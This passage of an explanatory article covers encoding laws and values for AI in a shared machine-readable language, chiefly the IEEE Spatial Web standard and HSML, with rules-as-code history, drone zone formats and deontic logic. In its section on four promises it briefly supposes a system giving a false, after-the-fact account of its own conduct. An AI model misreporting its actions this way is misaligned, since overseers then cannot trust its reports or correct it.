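# Representing Laws and Human Values in a Shared Machine-Readable Language for AI

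## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

A shared machine-readable language for laws and values is a formal notation for describing places, things, actions and the rules that apply to them, so that different AI systems interpret each description the same way. Some researchers and standards bodies propose using it to govern AI systems that act in the physical world, such as drones and self-driving cars. The best-known version is the Spatial Web standard, IEEE 2874-2025, with its Hyperspace Modeling Language (HSML), from the IEEE, the engineers' association that also standardised Wi-Fi. The idea draws on forty years of programmers' work turning statutes into software, and on a newer theory of how agents learn about their surroundings and act on them.

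A self-driving car may be on a two-lane road with a solid centre line when an ambulance comes up behind it with its siren on, and the only free space is across the line. To act lawfully, the car must determine its position on the road and which country it is in, because traffic law changes at borders. It must identify the rule that forbids crossing the line and the rule that requires drivers to make way for emergency vehicles. It must also determine which rule gives way when it cannot satisfy both. Countries differ on this. Some excuse a driver who crosses with care, while others expect the ambulance to wait. Finally, the car must connect a rising and falling noise with the legal category "emergency vehicle on a call". A human driver does all this in a second or two, mostly without noticing that the law is involved.

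### The basic vocabulary

A *modelling language* is a formal notation with fixed meanings for describing things, places, actions and rules, so that different machines interpret them the same way. Much as HTML describes the layout of a page, a modelling language would describe a strip of paint as a lane boundary on a particular road, under a particular authority's rules. Its terms come from an *ontology*, an agreed list of kinds of things and relations with definitions a machine can use. For example, an ontology might specify that an ambulance is a kind of emergency vehicle and that a lane is part of a road. Manufacturers need to share these definitions. If one manufacturer's ontology counts a private patient-transport van as an ambulance and another's does not, their cars will behave differently in front of the same van, even with identical traffic rules.

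A *norm* is a rule or standard that says what members of a group must, may or must not do, whether legal, ethical or customary. An *obligation* requires an action, a *prohibition* forbids one and a *permission* allows one. Prohibiting drivers from crossing a solid line is the same as obliging them not to cross it, and in the weakest sense a driver has permission to do whatever no norm prohibits. Lawmakers also grant permissions expressly, often to make an exception to a prohibition, as when a traffic code lets drivers cross a solid line to clear the way. Lawyers and logicians call a rule *defeasible* if it holds unless a stronger rule or an exception overrides it. An *encoding* is a formal, executable version of a legal text or other norm.

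A *world model* is an agent's internal model of its surroundings and how they change when it acts. *Grounding* is the connection between a symbol and what it stands for, through perception, use or shared practice. Engineers tend to think first of perception, such as cameras and microphones that connect the symbol "ambulance" to actual ambulances. *Societal Grounding Is Essential to Meaningful Language Use* argues that sensors alone are not enough, because speakers also fix what a word means by coordinating their usage with their community. Legal words depend heavily on this coordination, because no sensor can detect that a van is on an emergency call within the meaning of the traffic code.

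*Active inference* is a theory, developed chiefly by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, in which an agent acts to reduce uncertainty and to bring about the observations its world model marks as preferred. When its observations don't match the model, the agent can revise the model or act on its surroundings until they do. The agent's preferences are part of the model, represented as expectations about what it will observe, whereas more common methods use a separate reward.

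### The argument for a common language

*Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (Friston, Ramstead and colleagues, 2024), a white paper first circulated in 2022, argues that AIs lack a common language for communicating with one another and with people. All digital computers use binary code, and most AI algorithms take in and put out vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers. But vectors are only a medium, like sound in speech, and two systems can attach quite different meanings to the same numbers. Without a common language, each system has to develop its own categories for the world from scratch and cannot easily pass on what it has learned.

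They propose a shared protocol as the remedy. Each message between agents would have to state the sender's beliefs and how uncertain they are, identify the part of the shared model those beliefs concern, and declare the message's origin. The need to declare an origin leads them to spatial addresses, and then to the modelling language that an IEEE working group was drafting at the time.

Friston and his co-authors allow one possible exception, natural language. People can already talk to AIs in English, and AIs can talk to each other in it. Friston and his colleagues doubt that this is enough because when researchers used reinforcement learning to train systems to write prompts for language models, the results were often gibberish. They conclude that the models do not use or understand English as people do. The evidence is too thin to support that conclusion. It shows that models respond to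 strings no person would write, but not how well they follow the sentences people do write, which is what a rulebook in plain English would depend on. Language models have become far better at following such sentences since 2022, so natural language may turn out to work in most cases.

This argument is about machines pooling what they know, and law has little part in it. When the white paper discusses social harms such as discriminatory bias, it says they "cannot be resolved through narrowly technical means" and will probably also need regulation and new social policies.

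*The Future of Global AI Governance*, a 2023 report by the company VERSES, the law firm Dentons and the non-profit Spatial Web Foundation, moves from sharing knowledge to obeying the law. In its own summary of the report, which has the same title, VERSES argues that market-led and government-led approaches to regulation both target the firms that develop and deploy AI. Both neglect the systems themselves, which are moving toward making more of their own decisions and will need rules they can apply themselves. According to VERSES, this is possible only if the systems make sense of the world as people do, which requires a standard language covering space, meaning and society.

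*Revolutionary Proposal Emerges for Effective AI Governance*, a promotional article on HackerNoon, quotes a passage from the report that credits grounding AI in this way with "ensuring alignment with societal norms and values". "Ensuring" is far too strong. A driver can understand a speed limit and still break it, and a formal notation doesn't prevent a machine from doing the same. The closest thing to an enforcement mechanism in VERSES's summary is access control, in which the network would authenticate a system and authorise its activities. That would work wherever the system needs something from the network, such as a flight clearance or an unlocked gate, but a car needs nothing from the network to cross a painted line.

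Sayegh, Essafi Tremblay and colleagues at VERSES and the Spatial Web Foundation say in *The Spatial Web* that a machine must be able to read a law and also interpret it, including its intent and the context in which it applies. They want one standard way of encoding laws, since otherwise two systems could draw different conclusions from the same statute. The encodings would have to reflect amendments and precedents while remaining intelligible to the people the laws govern. They admit that coding a law's directives without ambiguity is a significant challenge. Sayegh (2023) goes further in a slide presentation, *The Future of AI and AI Governance in an Autonomous World*, calling the law inherently ambiguous and giving the example of a rule that drone operators must fly safely. He proposes that HSML could help to find such rules, so that legislators write future ones with machines in mind.

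### Four promises

In its summary, VERSES goes from a common language to machines that people can trust in a few sentences. It makes four separate promises in doing so, and any one of them could go unmet even if others are met.

Machines will interpret laws and values. The car, for example, will use an encoded traffic code and the situation on the road to work out whether it may cross the line at that moment. Values are harder to encode than laws in one respect, because no parliament enacts them and so they have no official text.

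Machines will also explain their actions. After crossing the line, the car could report the siren it detected and the exception it applied. The report is useful only if the siren and the exception actually caused the car to cross. It could read the same if a neural network had steered the car across and a rule engine had found a suitable clause afterwards.

People will be able to adjust the car's behaviour by correcting the encoding. Suppose the report shows that the car crossed where local law did not allow it. The correction will change what the car does next time, provided that the encoding controlled its behaviour. It also matters who makes the correction, because the manufacturer, the city and the passenger may each want a different one.

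VERSES expects people to grant AI systems autonomy in steps. It describes the exchange of explanations and corrections as an ongoing "conversation" that builds trust, and as trust grows, people can give up direct control. The 2023 report proposes a rating system for autonomous systems to support this process. But granting autonomy this way requires inferring from a system's good record in familiar situations that it will behave well in unfamiliar ones, and a language cannot supply that inference by itself.

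A system can fulfill some of the proposal's promises without fulfilling the others. Ordinary tax software can show how it reached a figure, and its makers change its rules every year, but nobody thinks it understands fairness. Conversely, a system might read a statute very well and still give a false account of its own conduct.

### Who is behind it

The case for the language comes largely from people with a stake in it. Gabriel René and Dan Mapes founded VERSES in 2018. Both are among the white paper's twenty authors, all of whom are listed with the company's research lab. Friston was the company's chief scientist. The Spatial Web Foundation promotes the protocol and partnered with the IEEE in 2020 to lead work on the standard. The law firm Dentons provided the legal expertise for the 2023 report.

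When the report came out, VERSES (2023) was offering an assistant called GIA and a "network operating system" called KOSM, on which such assistants would run and share knowledge. The accompanying release promoted "law as code", meaning regulations in machine-readable form. By April 2026, the company had shifted its focus to Genius, software for predictions and decisions under uncertainty, and to financial firms as customers (VERSES, 2026). Its work for one large investor included a causal model of markets to guide asset allocation.

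The founders resigned in February, and VERSES (2026) cited personal reasons. On 18 June, VERSES (2026) announced that Friston had also resigned and that it would end its AI research and operations, so it no longer sells AI products. The company blamed limited capital, market conditions, the state of its products and the time it would take to earn revenue. Its exit removes a firm that was building products on the language, but doesn't settle whether the language is a good one.

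The standard still exists, although the company's AI business has ended. *IEEE Spatial Web Standard Approved* restates the original goal of a digital representation of people, places and processes that machines can act on while staying in line with human systems of law.

### Older attempts

Much of "law as code" is older than VERSES. In 1986 Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and colleagues at Imperial College London published *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*. They translated a large part of the 1981 Act into Prolog, a programming language in which a program consists of facts and if-then rules. The Act's opening provision becomes a rule of roughly this form:

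> A person acquires British citizenship at birth if the person was born in the United Kingdom, and the birth took place after the Act came into force, and a parent was at that time a British citizen or settled in the United Kingdom.

To determine whether a particular person is a citizen, the program works backwards. It finds a rule that has citizenship as its conclusion and tries to establish each condition, using further rules where they exist (such as the definition of "settled") and otherwise asking the user. The chain of rules it followed then serves as an explanation of the answer. The program could also handle some defeasible provisions. For example, the Act presumes that a newborn found abandoned in the country has a qualifying parent unless someone shows the contrary, and the program applies this presumption whenever it cannot prove the contrary.

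Within its limits, the 1986 program already interpreted a law and explained its conclusions, and a programmer could correct it by editing a rule. Those limits made the task easier. The Act mostly defines who is a citizen, so Sergot and his colleagues could largely avoid representing obligations and prohibitions. A user supplied the facts and decided whether an applicant was "of good character". The program only answered questions, so the issue of whether it would obey the Act did not arise. The car behind the solid line, by contrast, has to establish the facts itself and act on them.

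The Semantic Web addressed the other half of the problem, a vocabulary that many machines could share. In *Scientific American* in 2001, Tim Berners-Lee, James Hendler and Ora Lassila described web pages carrying statements that software agents could process to run errands such as booking a course of medical treatment. The World Wide Web Consortium standardised a format that breaks information into triples of subject, relation and object, as in "this vehicle – is a – ambulance", and a companion language for defining ontologies. Both found lasting uses in biomedicine and in the labels that help search engines recognise a recipe or a concert. The web of software agents did not arrive in the form they imagined. Annotating pages took work that mostly benefited others, and communities disagreed about categories. HSML faces the same difficulty, since a common language is of little use until others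 adopt it.

Governments took up the subject in public administration, where it is called *rules as code*. OpenFisca, a free program for calculating taxes and benefits, began in France in 2011. In New Zealand's 2018 *Better Rules* project, policy staff, legal drafters and programmers worked together on rules for people and rules for machines at the same time, on the theory that writing code exposes gaps in a draft while they can still be fixed. Sayegh similarly hopes that HSML will reveal ambiguous laws. In the 2020 OECD paper *Cracking the Code*, James Mohun and Alex Roberts argued that governments should publish official machine-readable versions of their rules, so that banks and employers would not each have to make their own translation.

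These programmes have mostly dealt with taxes, benefits and other entitlements, where the inputs are entries on a form and the output is a sum of money or a yes or no. Someone who thinks a benefits calculator applies the statute incorrectly can usually ask an official, and then a court, to review the result, because the enacted text remains the law and the code is one interpretation of it. A review of the car's decision would come after the car had crossed the line.

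## How the Spatial Web standard describes places, actions and rules

The Spatial Web standard lets software check whether a machine's action is legal before the machine takes it. The machine sends a description of what it is about to do, the software compares the description with the rules of the place where the action will happen, and the machine then goes ahead, changes its plan or stops. This only works if the place, the machine, the plan and the rules are all described in the same notation, and most of the standard concerns how to write these descriptions.

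The IEEE's standards board approved IEEE 2874-2025 on 28 May 2025. According to IEEE (2025), the standard includes an ontology of objects, relationships and activities, a format for querying what lies within a given range, a system of credentials, and a contracting language that both people and machines can read. Its text is identical to a base document supplied by the Spatial Web Foundation. The IEEE lists Gabriel René as chair of the working group, and in 2023 he was running both VERSES and the foundation. Approval shows that the document passed the IEEE's process, but it is weaker evidence that engineers outside VERSES and the foundation have tried to build anything from it.

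IEEE calls the standard a reference model on its working-group page. The standard lists the parts a Spatial Web system must have and the minimum each part must do, but leaves the detailed formats to further specifications. Programmers need those formats before two companies' systems can exchange a rule.

### Domains and their authorities

The basic unit is the *domain*, an entity with a lasting identity to which rights and rules can attach. The IEEE P2874 Working Group's *Spatial Web Protocol, Architecture and Governance*, a set of slides on the draft standard, sorts domains into six types: geographic places, concepts, organisations, agents, persons and things. A hospital would be at least two domains, the organisation and the place it occupies. Their boundaries differ, so a nurse on a home visit is inside the organisation but outside the building. The rules on patient records still apply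 to her, but the rules on visiting hours do not.

A *domain authority* is the party with the credentials to set a domain's norms and the terms on which others make contracts there. A hospital might get its credentials from the city and the city from the state, but the chain has to end with someone whose authority comes from outside the network. For example, a registry can record that a ministry governs the airspace over a town, but the ministry's authority comes from a statute and would remain if the registry were wrong. Since anyone with the right software can issue a credential, each machine also needs a list of trusted issuers, which a manufacturer or regulator has to write.

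The *Universal Domain Graph* is a distributed database of all the relationships between all known domains. The working group calls it a global commons and a public utility. It would record, for example, that a ward belongs to a hospital, that the hospital lies in a city, and that a drone belongs to a courier company. A machine could use the graph to find out whose rules apply at a given spot. The relationships can overlap as well as nest. This is necessary because a helicopter pad on a hospital roof may be regulated by both a health ministry and an aviation authority.

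Each entity also needs an identifier. In the Spatial Web Foundation's *SWIDs and SWID Documents* (2025), this is a decentralised identifier, a type of web address standardised by the World Wide Web Consortium. It leads to a short document containing public keys that others can use to check the entity's signatures. The foundation adds a requirement that the document list at least one network address for messages in the Spatial Web's own protocol, so some server must answer messages for every place, person and thing with an identifier. A city that wanted to register each of its parks would have to run those servers or pay someone to do it.

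The Spatial Web Foundation's *The did:swid DID Method* (2025) describes one way to create an identifier. The owner generates a pair of cryptographic keys, then puts the public key and the network address into the first entry of a log. A hash function, which turns any text into a short string that is practically unique to that text, converts this entry into the identifier. An impostor who swapped in a different key would get a different identifier. If the owner later changes keys or moves to another server, they add a new signed entry to the log, along with the hash of the previous entry.

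This procedure shows that control of the identifier has passed down an unbroken chain of keys, but not that the person holding the keys works for the hospital. To confirm their employment, the drone has to rely on a credential from someone who has checked it.

### Hyperspace

The working group defines *hyperspace* as "a set of elements with paths between them" and adds that this is equivalent to a category. In mathematics, a category consists of objects and arrows between them. An arrow *f* from A to B and an arrow *g* from B to C combine into an arrow from A to C, written *g* ∘ *f*. Every object has an arrow that stays where it is, and the grouping of a series of arrows makes no difference:

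> *h* ∘ (*g* ∘ *f*) = (*h* ∘ *g*) ∘ *f*

For example, a walking route from the pharmacy to the lift and one from the lift to the ward join into a route from the pharmacy to the ward.

Geographic space is one case of hyperspace. Its elements are positions, or the cells of a grid laid over the globe, and its paths are routes. One of the working group's sample queries looks up what lies within a given hexagonal cell of the map. An organisation chart is another case, with people as elements and reporting lines as paths. The vector spaces in which AI models represent words are also hyperspaces. The working group allows a path to be a process or a program, so a surgical procedure could count as a path from one state of a patient to another.

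A category by itself contains no distances, so finding what is near requires adding them. The working group adopts geography's maxim that near things are more related than distant ones, and it treats location in hyperspace as the best way to organise most information. But "near" can mean ten metres in one space, two reporting lines in another and a small angle between two vectors in a third, and there is no general way to convert between these measures.

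Nearness also matters less in law than in geography. Whether a drone breaks the rule depends on which side of a prohibited zone's boundary it is on, even if only by a metre. Applying a place-bound rule mostly means checking whether a point falls within a boundary, at what height and at what time, which ordinary mapping software can already do. Hyperspace adds a single form of query that could combine physical and organisational conditions, such as a request for every robot within fifty metres whose operator reports to the head of pharmacy. That would be convenient, but the definition of hyperspace covers almost any network, so adopting it does little to determine how to describe a particular rule.

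Even in ordinary geographic data, undeclared coordinate systems can introduce errors of up to 21 kilometres, according to the Open Geospatial Consortium (OGC), which sets standards for map data. The OGC also lists confusion between two measures of height as a problem. Satellite receivers measure height from a smooth mathematical model of the Earth, while most maps measure it from close to sea level, and in much of western Europe the two differ by more than forty metres. Two drones with the same definition of "height limit" could therefore fly forty metres apart if they measured height differently. The OGC proposes standards with executable validation rules, which could make software reject records that don't declare their reference system. HSML would need similar checks before anyone relied on it for a flight ceiling.

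### Agents, activities and norms

An *agent* is a domain that senses its surroundings, keeps a model of them and acts to achieve goals. The draft also grades agents by level of intelligence. An agent's actions are called *activities*, and HSML describes each one by its preconditions and consequences. For example, a drone needs a charged battery and clear space above it to take off, and is airborne afterward. Researchers at the Stanford Research Institute used the same scheme in 1971 for STRIPS, a program that planned a robot's movements by chaining actions so that the consequences of one met the preconditions of the next.

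The standard also allows a legal requirement to be a precondition, so a planner that checks for a charged battery before take-off can check for a licence in the same way.

A *credential* is information that lets its holder make claims others can verify. The sample in the Spatial Web Foundation's identifier specification comes from a domain authority, is valid from July 2025 to August 2034, and certifies that a person is a member of a domain and of a loyalty programme. It also has a field for the holder's "abilities", which contains only an ellipsis. That field could be the most important one in a robot's credential, because it could state what the robot is allowed to do.

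A *contract* specifies the details of a general activity. For example, if the activity is "an agent delivers a package to a place before a deadline", the contract would name the agent, the package, the place and the hour. *Norms* are constraints on activities, and the working group attaches each norm to the domain whose authority set it.

*The Future Of Governance in the Autonomous Age* (Rene, 2023), a slide deck for an industry conference, gives an example sentence built from the twelve elements of an earlier version of HSML. An identified robot has the right, under an authority (Health and Human Services) and within a domain (a medical centre), to take blood pressure. A certificate represents that right and supports the claim that the robot is able to take blood pressure. The remaining elements specify the action, the patient, the room, the present time, physical rather than virtual reality,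 and a private communication channel.

The patient in this sentence fills the slot called "asset", and none of the twelve slots is specifically for recording whether the patient agreed. A hospital could add consent as a precondition, and the later draft gives persons their own type. Still, people who fill in a template tend to supply the information it has slots for, so the choice of slots will affect which norms they write down.

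The *Hyperspace Transaction Protocol* (HSTP) carries messages between machines and can run over different kinds of network connection. Each message is an instance of an activity and expresses a desired change in the state of the world. Web browsers mostly use HTTP to request pages from a server, whereas a drone would use HSTP to request a change such as entering a particular airspace. The reply would depend on whether the rules allow it.

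### A drone asks to cross a hospital's airspace

Suppose a courier's drone is carrying laboratory samples across a city, and the shortest route passes over a hospital with a helicopter pad. The rules and numbers below are invented, but the steps follow the working group's design.

The drone's software first queries the Universal Domain Graph for the domains along its route. It finds three with authority over this stretch: the hospital, the city and the state. This overlap is realistic. CORDIS's *Creating the 21st century spatial ecosystem*, the European Commission's record of a drone project, notes that aviation authorities are responsible for flight safety and municipalities for the territory, and that these responsibilities overlap at low altitude.

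Next, the software fills in the activity:

The action "Cross" takes a drone, an airspace, a route, a height and a start time. Its preconditions are that the operator holds a valid certificate, the battery covers the route with a reserve, and the norms of every domain on the route allow the crossing. Its consequence is that the drone is inside the airspace from the start time until it leaves on the far side.

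The request is to fly at 50 metres, directly over the pad, at 14:00. The hospital's server verifies the issuer's signature on the operator's certificate and checks that the certificate is in date and that the issuer has not revoked it. A valid signature shows that the aviation authority issued the certificate and that nobody has altered it since. However, the hospital has only the drone's own report of its battery level.

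The server then compares the request with the norms of all three domains. A helicopter is due at 14:05.

| Domain | Norm | 50 m over the pad, 14:00 | 80 m by the eastern edge, 14:10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Keep 150 m from the pad for ten minutes before a landing | Fails | Passes |
| City | Stay above 60 m over hospitals | Fails | Passes |
| State | Stay below 120 m | Passes | Passes |

The working group describes two ways for an authority to respond. The first is *filtering*, in which the authority approves the activity, prohibits it or asks for changes. A hospital can filter single requests, as here, or whole classes of activity, such as every crossing by a drone with a camera running. Under filtering, the hospital refuses the courier's request, and the courier's software has to find an alternative.

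The other is *modulation*. The hospital creates a new, more specific activity that it does approve, such as a crossing at 80 metres along the eastern edge of the site at 14:10. Both sides can state in advance which changes they require or will accept. If the courier has declared that it accepts delays of up to fifteen minutes and detours of up to a kilometre, the two systems can settle the matter without a person. If the hospital also demands live video and the courier has ruled that out, they cannot agree. The new activity must still satisfy the city and the state, since the hospital could propose a height that suits its own needs but that the city forbids.

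The simplest way to combine the levels is to require all of them to agree. If *D(a)* is the set of domains in which an activity *a* takes place, then:

> *a* may go ahead if its preconditions hold and, for every domain *d* in *D(a)*, the norms of *d* allow *a*.

This formula works for the table above, but it fails when one rule should override another. Suppose national law lets flights carrying donor organs cross any hospital's airspace. A hospital's ban would still block such a flight, because one objection is enough. The system has to treat the ban as a defeasible rule, one that the national permission overrides.

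Another limit of filtering and modulation is that they start with a request, while many legal duties are triggered by an event. If an unscheduled helicopter approaches while the drone is over the site, the drone may have a duty to get out of the way, but the hospital has no request to approve or refuse. The siren in the opening example likewise creates a duty for the car without anyone making a request. A contract could include the duty as a term, but the drone's own software would then have to detect the event and act on it.

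A drone can also act without requesting permission. Rene's slides proposed addressing this with Conductiv, a VERSES product meant to make devices aware of location and policy, so that the rules would be enforceable in the hardware. This would cover only devices whose makers install it.

### What the standard leaves open

The working group expects norms from different levels to conflict and requires the architecture to be able to represent these conflicts. Suppose the city raises its minimum height over hospitals to 90 metres, while the hospital sets a ceiling of 70 metres on days when helicopters train. No height satisfies both, so a system that meets the requirement would record that the two norms conflict in this airspace on those days. The requirement does not determine which norm the drone should follow.

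Norms should also go through the same kind of validation as activities, because making a rule is itself an act that an authority may not be entitled to perform. If the hospital tried to ban flights over the public road outside, the system could check whether the hospital's credentials cover the road, much as a court might ask whether a council had the power to pass a by-law.

The working group points to existing frameworks for describing norms formally and working out what they require. According to its slides, HSML's activities, contracts and credentials "could be implemented via these systems". So HSML would state what a rule is about and where it applies, and other software would derive the consequences. But such frameworks differ in how they handle exceptions and conflicts. If a car maker and a city choose different ones, their software may reach opposite conclusions from the same encoded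 rule. Sayegh and his colleagues wanted a single standard to prevent such disagreements.

The standard calls for implementation standards for HSML, HSTP, the Universal Domain Graph, a framework for developing agents and a set of domain-specific architectures. All five were still in development after the standard was ratified. For governance, it calls for only a recommended practice, which in the IEEE's usage contains advice rather than the requirements found in a standard. The part of the system closest to law would therefore be the least binding on the people who build it.

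### The specifications and their use in 2026

The identifier specifications are the most concrete of the published follow-up documents, but they are early drafts. The Spatial Web Foundation dated one of them 26 September 2025, four months after the IEEE's vote, and numbered it version 0.1. Its companion on creating identifiers is an editor's draft with the same document number, and its "Security and Privacy Considerations" section contains only the word "TODO". This is a serious gap, because the system is meant to decide which robots may enter a hospital. A "Designated Authority" is to manage the system's central registry, but neither document says who that will be.

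The IEEE's page lists no other active projects for the working group, so the foundation appears to be responsible for the follow-up work. The IEEE approved a reference model that sets requirements for HSML and HSTP, but VERSES's *Use case*, a short promotional post, describes HSML and HSTP themselves as "global IEEE-approved standards".

VERSES said in the same post that it was integrating both into its products, but VERSES AI (2026) has since announced the end of its AI operations. The Spatial Web's promoters say NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory has used it to let digital twins, which are computer models of physical equipment, work across different platforms. That would be a real use of the shared descriptions of objects, but two simulators can share a model of a rover without anyone encoding a law.

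Work on HSML continues. *The Spatial Web as a Knowledge Graph* (KGC, 2026), a talk from a conference on knowledge graphs, presents the language to database specialists as a way to put actions, rules and permissions into the graph itself. According to the abstract, most systems leave these in application code. The complaint is fair, and it supports a more modest case for HSML than VERSES made in 2023. A company might well want its warehouse rules in one place where staff can read and change them, even if no government ever publishes a statute in the language.

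### Flying Forward 2020

VERSES has presented Flying Forward 2020, an EU research project on drones in cities, as proof that the approach works on real machines and real laws. The project had a budget of €6 million and twelve partners across six countries, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Europe's Flying Forward 2020 project marks first anniversary with six deliverables*. It began in December 2020. The partners set out to build a governance model, an identity scheme for drones and operators, a digital map infrastructure, interoperability frameworks, and a version of the drone rules that machines could read and execute. They tested these in five "living labs" in Eindhoven, Milan, Zaragoza, Tartu and Oulu.

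For the legal work, the researchers first identified the relevant European and national legislation. They then planned to connect its wording to ConceptNet, a network of everyday concepts and the relations between them, so that software could interpret the rules by their meaning. According to the CORDIS report on the first eighteen months, early experiments "seem promising", and the project would make existing drone regulation machine-interpretable and machine-executable "as far as possible" by its end.

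The final report, also from CORDIS, describes a more limited result. The team converted individual sentences of the rules into machine-readable instructions and organised them into an ontology and a searchable database. Operators could consult the database before preparing the risk assessment that European regulators require for more demanding flights, and municipalities could use it to get a basic understanding of the rules. The team also developed and tested methods of extracting information from rules "in order to try" to express them as executable law, and produced studies of how to annotate legal text. The database is useful to a person planning a flight, but much more would be needed for a drone to apply the rules in the air. Neither report mentions HSML.

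VERSES's demonstrable contribution was the map infrastructure. For the Eindhoven trials, it supplied its KOSM operating system, then spelled COSM OS. High Tech Campus Eindhoven's *HTCE Successfully Completes Demonstrations for the FF2020 Project* (2022) describes drones flying beyond their operators' line of sight to patrol the campus, inspect buildings, and deliver defibrillators, meals and packages. The campus says that COSM OS allows the drones' behaviour to be governed, but it does not describe a case in which the software applied a rule. In Unmanned Airspace's *HTCE shares lessons learned during Flying Forward 2020 living lab demonstrations*, the campus also reports shortcomings and obstacles in several aspects of drone operations, which it passed on to the other four sites.

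Accounts of the later demonstrations come mostly from the company's publicity. In VERSES's *Flying Forward 2020 Autonomous Drone Demonstration in Zaragoza, Spain*, a drone monitors a crowd of more than 350,000 people at the city's main festival. A company press release, reprinted as Asian Surveying & Mapping's *VERSES Completes EU Funded Autonomous Drone Governance Program* (2023), covers the last two cities. In Oulu the partners used KOSM to map routes and landing zones by mobile signal strength and to inspect winter roads, and in Tartu they used it to monitor solar panels. Mapping signal strength and finding dirty panels are practical tasks that do not test whether a machine can interpret a law.

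According to CORDIS, the deliverables include a report evaluating whether the project met its objectives, with an assessment of the final tests of all the demonstrators' tools and components against the applicable regulations. That assessment measures whether the equipment and flights complied, but a flight can comply without machine-readable rules if its operators read the regulations, apply for permission and draw the route on a map, as drone operators have done for years. The summary of final results contains no figures on how many rules the team encoded, how often the encodings agreed with a lawyer's reading, or whether a drone ever rejected an unlawful instruction.

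VERSES nevertheless says that HSML and HSTP enabled the drones "to interpret and abide by laws in real-time". The only support for this claim is the company's own statement. A convincing test would give the system requests that the law allows, requests that it forbids, and a few where two rules conflict, then compare its decisions with those of a drone lawyer who had not seen the system's answers. It would also repeat the flights with the encoded rules switched off, to show whether the rules changed what the drones did.

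### Rules that regulators already publish as data

While VERSES and its partners were developing a general language, regulators began publishing some rules for specific places as data in much narrower formats. Under EU Regulation 2019/947, for example, a state that sets up special zones for drones must publish them in a common digital format. EUROCAE, the European standards body for aviation electronics, specified one such format in its 2020 standard ED-269.

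An ED-269 record for the hospital would give the boundary as a circle or polygon, the lower and upper height limits, and whether each height is measured from the ground or from sea level. It would also give the hours when the zone applies and a reason from a fixed list, such as air traffic, privacy or noise. The rule takes one of four values: flight is prohibited, requires authorisation, is subject to conditions, or is unrestricted. The record also includes the responsible authority and its contact details. EUROCAE's later ED-318 covers the exchange of zone data more broadly and builds on GeoJSON, a format that most mapping software reads.

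Many drones on sale in Europe must be able to load such data and warn the pilot of a possible breach. The warning requires almost no interpretation, because the drone compares its position, height and clock with the numbers in the record. The rule has only four possible values, so an engineer can test every one. Zones with conditions are harder, because national datasets often put the conditions in a free-text message for the pilot, which the drone cannot apply.

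Britain's traffic rules are going through a similar change. Speed limits, parking bays, weight limits and banned turns on particular streets mostly come from traffic regulation orders, legal documents that councils have traditionally published as prose and maps. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets ministers require traffic authorities to send the details to a central digital platform. The Department for Transport's data model for these digital orders links each regulation to a place and to conditions such as time of day, vehicle type or possession of a permit. Conditions can be combined with "and" and "or", so an order can express "no lorries over 7.5 tonnes, except permit holders, on weekdays" without free text.

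The ISO 24315 series, on the management of electronic traffic regulations, covers how rules get from the authority to the vehicle. It defines a vocabulary and outlines how such a system should operate. The aim is to ensure that the rules a car receives are authentic and up to date. The Spatial Web standard uses credentials and domain authorities for this purpose, but ISO 24315 covers only one field of law, with already recognised authorities.

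These formats would help the car behind the solid line only a little. A digital order could give it the speed limit on that stretch. In Britain, the rule against crossing the line comes from national regulations on traffic signs, and the expectation that drivers make way for ambulances comes from the Highway Code. Neither is specific to one street, so neither is in the street's traffic order. The formats express what is forbidden or required in a place, when, and for whom, but not how one rule gives way to another.

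HSML is supposed to go further by describing what the machine intends to do, so a rule could cover photographing patients as well as entering the airspace. It would also apply several authorities' rules to one request, describe hospital corridors and warehouses in the same terms as airspace, and let a machine present its credentials automatically. An HSML domain could take its boundary, heights and hours from an ED-269 record, so the hospital would not have to draw its zone twice.

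For the courier's drone, the zone record lists "requires authorisation" and a telephone number, so someone at the courier company calls the hospital. An employee there checks the helicopter schedule and suggests ten past two. HSML and HSTP would replace that call with an exchange between two servers, but only if the hospital first writes down everything its employee considers before answering.

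## Writing legal rules in formal logic

The simplest way to write down what the hospital's employee considers is as rules of the form "if these conditions hold, then this follows". Sergot, Kowalski and their colleagues encoded much of the British Nationality Act this way, but the form does not suit the rule about the solid line. "If the line is solid, the car does not cross it" is a claim about what cars do, and it becomes false as soon as one driver crosses. A law still holds when someone breaks it, so the notation has to distinguish what happens from what ought to happen.

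Exceptions cause a separate problem. In classical logic, a conclusion that follows from some facts still follows when more facts are added. If "solid line" implies "do not cross", then "solid line and approaching emergency vehicle" implies it too. A programmer can write the exception into the condition, as in "if the line is solid and no emergency vehicle is approaching". But British drivers may also cross to pass a stationary vehicle or a slow road-maintenance vehicle, and the programmer would have to rewrite the rule every time a legislature or a court added another case.

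### Obligatory, permitted and forbidden

Deontic logic, the logic of duties and permissions, puts an operator in front of a statement. If *p* stands for "the car crosses the line", O*p* means that *p* is obligatory. The operators for "permitted" and "forbidden" then follow by definition:

> P*p* = ¬O¬*p* (crossing is permitted if not crossing is not obligatory)
>
> F*p* = O¬*p* (crossing is forbidden if not crossing is obligatory)

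Starting from O is a convention, since P would work equally well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) traces versions of this scheme as far back as William of Ockham, and credits Georg Henrik von Wright's 1951 work with making the subject a full branch of symbolic logic.

These definitions capture only weak permission, the absence of a prohibition. Under them, an act also cannot be both permitted and forbidden, because one is the negation of the other. Real legal systems contain such conflicts, as when a national statute permits a flight that a by-law forbids. To record such a conflict, a notation needs a separate operator for permission.

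Standard deontic logic, the system logicians have studied most, adds two axioms to classical logic:

> O(*p* → *q*) → (O*p* → O*q*)
>
> O*p* → ¬O¬*p*

Under the first axiom, if *p* ought to be the case, and it ought to be that *p* implies *q*, then *q* ought to be the case. The other axiom rules out conflicting duties. A technical rule also makes every logical truth obligatory. Logicians interpret O*p* as true if *p* holds in every acceptable way the world could be. The system has no axiom leading from O*p* to *p*, so it allows for people breaking their duties.

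If the car must not cross, but must make way for the ambulance and can do so only by crossing, then crossing is both obligatory and forbidden, which the second axiom rules out. Dropping that axiom doesn't help much. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox*, a single pair of conflicting duties in systems of this family makes everything obligatory and everything forbidden. For example, the car would have duties to turn left, to reverse, and to do neither.

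### Chisholm's puzzle

Many legal duties arise only because someone has broken another duty. A late taxpayer owes interest, and a careless driver owes damages. In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed that standard deontic logic cannot state such duties properly. His example has four sentences about a man called Jones, with *g* for "Jones goes to help his neighbours" and *t* for "Jones tells them he is coming":

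- Jones ought to go: O*g*
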